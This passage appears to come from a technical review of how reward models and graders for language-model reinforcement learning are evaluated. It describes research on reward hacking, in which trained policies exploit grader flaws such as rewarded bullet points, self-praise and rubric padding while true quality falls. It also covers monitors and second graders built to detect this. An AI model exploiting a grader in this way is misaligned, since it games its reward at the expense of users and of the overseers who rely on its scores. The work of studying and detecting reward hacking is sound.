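To test whether the benchmark predicts selection, Malik and colleagues had one model write 16 answers to each question from seven tests of maths, programming, knowledge and other skills. They then calculated how well each of 113 reward models would do if it picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation with the benchmark score was 0.87. Some correlation is expected, because a reward model that always scores the better of two answers higher will always pick the best one. But the 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent, and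 the correlation may be lower among the few good ones that a developer would consider. It may also differ for answers written by other models.

### The weaker link to training

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a version of Tulu 3 trained on the same preferences without a separate reward model.

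Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores did much worse than this. They had started from a different model than the policy or been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a good reward model's recipe to train their own from the policy's starting point, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

The result reported for each reward model comes from the best checkpoint across several runs. A run that peaked early and then got worse therefore counts the same as one that kept its gains, which may hide differences between the reward models.

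Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a sharper mismatch. They study reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were almost equally accurate on three sets of labelled pairs:

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, as pairs | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B: accuracy | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-14B: accuracy | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
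| RRM-32B: right verdicts with unsound reasons | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B: right verdicts with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, once with Qwen3-14B as the grader and once with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On tests of maths, science, programming and general requests, the policy kept improving when Qwen3-14B graded it, but its average collapsed when RRM-32B did.

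They attribute the collapse to the unsound reasons. In their example, a grader correctly prefers the more sympathetic of two replies to someone whose presentation went badly, but does so because the reply uses bullet points. A benchmark counts this verdict as correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts will learn to use bullet points.

To test this explanation, they calculated a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which a grader gives both the right verdict and a sound reason. Across the graders they had used for training, this score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the policy's final results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

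There were only seven graders, though, and RRM-32B accounts for most of the difference between the two correlations. Excluding it from the published scores raises the correlation for accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 0.37 to 0.81 and lowers the one for fidelity from 0.95 to 0.90. Accuracy therefore predicted results fairly well for the other six graders, but it did not predict RRM-32B's failure, which a developer would most want to foresee. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether a grader's reasons matched them, so the fidelity score may favour graders whose reasons resemble Gemini's.

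### Scores that lie too close together

One reason why accuracy can fail to predict training is that it ignores the distance between scores. Razin and colleagues measure this distance by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the outputs that the policy $\pi$ produces for a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent outputs:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right]$$

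An output that the policy almost never produces hardly affects this figure, however extreme its score.

Let $V$ be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the prompts. Razin and colleagues prove that the time until true quality rises by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. When the scores of likely outputs barely differ, the gradient (the direction and size of each update) is close to zero. The proof shows that it also can't grow quickly, because its rates of change are close to zero too. Low variance therefore guarantees slow training, but training can also be slow when variance is high, because the bound is only a minimum.

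Suppose a policy can produce four outputs, whose true order from worst to best is D, A, B, C. One grader orders all of them correctly, while the other spreads them out more but reverses B and C:

| Output | Probability | Ordered grader | Spread grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (worst) | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.495 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| C (best) | 0.005 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Reward variance | | 0.0025 | 0.160 |
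| Pairwise accuracy | | 100% | 83% |

The spread grader's variance is about 63 times the ordered grader's, so if everything else in the bound is equal, the minimum time is about four times as long with the ordered grader. The policy produces A or B 99% of the time, and the ordered grader scores them only 0.01 apart. About 99% of the ordered grader's small variance comes from C and D, which the policy rarely produces.

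The spread grader is better than the ordered grader only for short training runs. With the spread grader, the policy quickly learns to produce B instead of A, which is a real improvement. But this grader scores B above C, the best output, so a policy that trains on it for long enough will settle on B. With the ordered grader, the policy would eventually settle on C.

Which grader is better also depends on the policy. Suppose a stronger policy produces B and C 49.5% of the time each, and A and D 0.5% each. The ordered grader's variance is then 0.063 and the spread grader's is only 0.009, and the spread grader puts the two common outputs in the wrong order. Razin and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the policy can reverse which reward model is better, so no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

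A perfectly accurate reward function can still make training arbitrarily slow, as the first section mentioned. Razin and colleagues also prove that for any starting policy, some almost completely inaccurate reward function makes training fast. That function scores one good output far above everything else and orders the rest wrongly. For training to be fast, the policy must already produce that output occasionally, because the time needed grows as the output's starting probability falls. Both this proof and the one about different policies assume a very simple policy that stores a separate adjustable number for each possible output.

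Their experiments used ordinary language models, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and smaller policies. In the main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on seven reward functions. Five were learned reward models. The sixth was a strong existing reward model that stood in for true quality, and the seventh was a copy of the sixth that kept its ranking but compressed its scores.

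After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and −0.51 with accuracy on outputs from elsewhere. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Two of the seven functions were perfectly accurate but had the lowest variance, one of them because the experimenters had compressed its scores, so the negative correlations don't mean that accuracy does harm.

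In the first passes, training on some learned reward models raised true quality faster than training on true quality itself. With longer training on the learned models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance also did not make up for inaccuracy. Among four public reward models, an inaccurate one had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in the reward model's own score, but true quality did not rise to match.

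Reward variance is easy to measure before training because it requires no labels. A developer generates several outputs per prompt and scores them. To compare graders, the developer must first put their scores on a common scale, since doubling every score quadruples the variance. Random noise in the scores also raises the variance, so the developer should grade some outputs repeatedly to estimate the noise variance and subtract it.

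### Groups of outputs with identical rewards

If every output in a group gets the same score, the reward variance is zero and the GRPO formula for an output's advantage divides zero by zero. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation in the denominator, which makes every advantage 0 instead of undefined. The group's scores then have no effect on the policy, but any penalty for moving away from the starting policy still applies.

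With a pass/fail grader, a policy that passes with probability $p$ produces a group of $K$ equal scores with probability

$$p^K + (1-p)^K$$

In a group of eight, the chance that all samples get the same pass-or-fail result is 0.8% when the policy passes half the time, 43% when it passes 90% of the time and 92% when it passes 99%. Training therefore slows down as the policy approaches the grader's ceiling. In the running example, if a group contains only programs like S5 and S6, every program scores 100, so the policy gets no signal to prefer a tenfold speed-up to a fivefold one.

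Dividing by the standard deviation seems to solve the problem of scores that are close but not identical. In a group of four A's and four B's, both graders from the table give every A an advantage of −1 and every B an advantage of 1, although one grader scores A and B 0.01 apart and the other scores them 0.8 apart. Razin and colleagues' bound assumes no such division, so the factor of four doesn't apply directly to GRPO.

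But the division enlarges noise as much as real differences. Suppose each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 (4 points out of 100). B's average advantage stays close to 1 with the spread grader but falls to about 0.12 with the ordered grader, because most of the variation within the group is now noise. Normalising removes differences in scale between graders, but it cannot separate identical scores and helps little when differences are smaller than the noise.

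### Over-optimisation

The collapse in *R-Align* was over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Poor spacing can't explain it, because the reward rose steadily under both graders. The theorem on hackable reward functions showed that over-optimisation is possible in principle for almost any useful proxy.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models to maximise proxy reward models and measured the results with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that, beyond a certain point, optimising the proxy further lowered the gold score.

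Plots of this effect, such as those in the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), show how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ on the horizontal axis. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Picking the best of $n$ answers also changes which outputs a user sees. If scores never tie, the KL divergence from the original model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and only 5.9 for 1,000. Training has no such limit, which is probably one reason benchmark accuracy predicts the results of selection better than the results of training.

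Over-optimisation can occur even with an unbiased grader, meaning one whose errors average zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grader adds a random error with standard deviation 2 to the scores of outputs within one standard deviation of the mean, and scores all other outputs exactly.

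In this example, about 37% of outputs score at least 1, and their average quality is 0.74. Fewer than 2% score at least 4, and their average quality is only 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre outputs with large positive errors. As the threshold rises, the average stops falling at about 0.3 and then climbs slowly towards 1, although the paper states that it falls to 0. If the errors had the same distribution at every level of quality, raising the threshold would keep giving better outputs. The paper suggests that over-optimisation occurs with real reward models because their errors depend on quality.

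### Errors among the highest-scoring outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show how much more the errors at the top matter. They consider training that maximises the score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ allows the policy to move further. The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

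$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the true quality of the starting policy's outputs is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the scores are too. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of the outputs with score $u$, the trained policy's average quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

At a $\beta$ of 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's outputs come from the highest-scoring tenth of the starting outputs, and less than 1% come from the lowest-scoring half.

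The formula lets us compare two faulty graders directly. One reverses the order of the best half of the outputs, and the other reverses the order of the worst half. Each gets a quarter of all pairs wrong, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 75%. The starting policy's average quality is 0.50.

| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Quality, no errors | Quality, best half reversed | Quality, worst half reversed |
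|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The two graders give nearly the same result after light training, so a short trial run would not have shown the difference that appears after heavy training. By then, the policy trained with errors at the top has lost almost everything it had gained, while errors at the bottom have done no harm.

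Real graders tend to be least accurate when comparing strong answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and tested them on pairs of answers from a strong model and pairs from a weak one. The better answer scored higher under the rubrics in 66% of the weak model's pairs but only 40% of the strong model's. Ties counted as failures, so 40% doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than chance.

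They then asked GPT-4.1 to compare excellent answers to the same prompt and add rubric criteria that would distinguish them. This raised accuracy on the strong pairs to 48–49%. In training on medical questions, the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 22% with the original rubrics to 34% with the best revised rubrics. Over-optimisation still occurred, but much later in the run.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so some of this gain could reflect its own biases. The policy's score also rose on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by experts, from 0.30 to 0.35.

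These results suggest that a grader's overall accuracy is a worse check before training than its accuracy on a set containing only the answers it scores highest and excellent answers from stronger models.

### Planting a bias to watch the policy find it

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows all the errors the grader makes, so it is hard to tell when the policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known error to the reward. A language model scored each answer with a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The features were certain words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid layout. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in eight runs, using each feature once on instruction-following tasks and once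 on medical questions.

In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature, which became common between steps 68 and 478. The more strongly the feature was already associated with good answers, the sooner this happened. For instruction-following, the odds that a good answer had the feature, divided by the odds for other answers, were 1.09 for certain words, 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise. The policy began to exploit these features at steps 116, 301 and 478 respectively. The medical runs followed the same pattern, though six runs is a small sample. A developer who suspects a particular bias could measure this ratio before training.

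Exploitation did more damage with some biases than with others. The HealthBench score started at 42.8 and rose to 47.4 in a run without any added bias. With the bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1. With the bonuses for certain words and friendly closings, exploitation only reduced the gain, and the score rose to 44.4 and 43.2, respectively.

Wang and colleagues treat the rubric score without the bonus as the reference for true quality, and they checked it against human judgement. They sampled 24 steps from different runs, and two of the paper's authors divided up the responses and graded them with the same rubrics as the judge. The mean absolute error was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

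This shows that the judge applies the rubrics much as those two people do, but not that the rubrics capture quality, because a flaw in a rubric would affect both the judge and the graders. The graders split the work, so there is no figure for how closely two people agree. An average absolute error doesn't show whether the judge is too generous, or whether its errors grow late in a run, when the policy's answers have become unusual. The paper gives no baseline to compare the 0.095 with.

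The dates at which exploitation began depend little on this reference. Dating it requires a gap between the scores with and without the bonus, which is 0.5 times the share of answers that get the bonus, whatever the rubric score is. It also requires the feature to have become common among the highest-scoring answers. The dates therefore mark when the feature spread, but the claim that quality stopped rising still depends on the judge.

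### Fresh samples from the policy

A reference set needs renewing as the policy changes, so the simplest check during training is to periodically sample new outputs and test the grader on them.

Experiments by Razin and colleagues show that testing a reward model on old outputs, or on outputs from other models, can be misleading. A reward model trained only on other models' outputs ordered 76% of pairs of such outputs correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy. One trained only on the policy's outputs ordered 63% of the other models' pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. The first would have scored higher on a benchmark of other models' outputs. But reward models like it, accurate on outputs from elsewhere but not on the policy's own, were poor for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

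Labels are the main cost. Razin and colleagues got theirs from another reward model for almost nothing, but a developer who needs human labels has to pay for a new batch with each check. Some warning signs need no labels, such as falling reward variance, a growing share of groups in which every output gets the same score, or a phrase that spreads through the highest-scoring outputs.

Wang and colleagues automated the search for such patterns. They gave a language-model agent the outputs and scores from each step, but not the hidden bonus, and asked when exploitation began. The agent found exploitation in all six runs, at a cost of about 5 cents per run. It placed the start within 16 steps of the reference step in five runs and 82 steps late in the other. A simpler monitor that read a few fixed samples in isolation missed exploitation in three of the six runs. The comparison covers only runs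 in which the policy exploited the bias, so it does not measure the false-alarm rate.

### A second grader that training never uses

Developers can also score the policy's outputs with a second grader that isn't used in the reward. If the training score rises and the second grader's score doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the first grader.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. In each run, either a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, decided which rubric criteria an answer met. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies judged the same criteria. They measured exploitation as the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected.

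With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. HealthBench scores confirmed the difference for the medical runs. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept improving to the end.

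In this case, a check before training had ranked the two graders correctly. On the starting policy's outputs, the weak grader agreed with the three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed with them on 92% of both. The check could not have shown how quickly the weak grader's errors would accumulate, or when to stop training.

The panel needs three calls to leading models for each criterion, so scoring 300 prompts with ten criteria each would take 9,000 calls at every checkpoint. To avoid these calls, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that uses only the policy. They put the rubric into the prompt, have the policy generate answers, and then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric in the prompt. The signal rises as the policy learns to meet the rubric when the prompt doesn't include it. Within each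 run, the signal's correlation with the panel's scores was 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one stronger judge from another model family instead of three, running it every 20 steps on questions unlike those in training, and cautions that this judge is not ground truth. A second judge helps only as far as its errors are independent of the first judge's, and sharing a rubric limits that independence. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but strong judges without it preferred the original model's. The rubric rewarded completeness, and the trained model's answers had become less accurate and less concise.

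If the developer uses the second grader to choose a checkpoint, that checkpoint needs a test on new prompts, for the same reason that a grader chosen on a reference set does.

### Scheduled expert review

Experts can catch errors that every automatic grader shares. Zhang and colleagues say the standard remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new human feedback periodically and use it to update the reward model, but they call this costly and slow. Wang and colleagues checked only 24 steps because they consider frequent human grading throughout a run infeasible. The case for scheduled reviews therefore rests more on reasoning than on experiments comparing training with and without them.

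A developer can estimate in advance how much expert time a review will take. Suppose experts compare the current policy's answers with those of an earlier checkpoint, without knowing which is which. If the earlier answers are truly better 70% of the time, about 47 comparisons are enough to detect this in four reviews out of five. If they are better only 60% of the time, the same detection rate requires about 194. At ten minutes per comparison, a review takes about 8 hours of expert time in the first case and 32 in the second. A small review can therefore detect a collapse like the one in *R-Align*, but it would probably miss a slow decline like the one Mahmoud and colleagues observed.

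To get the most from those hours, the developer can supplement the fixed dates with a review whenever the training score and the second grader's score begin to diverge. The experts should see both a random sample, which shows how good the policy's answers are on average, and the highest-scoring answers, where an exploited error is likely to appear first.
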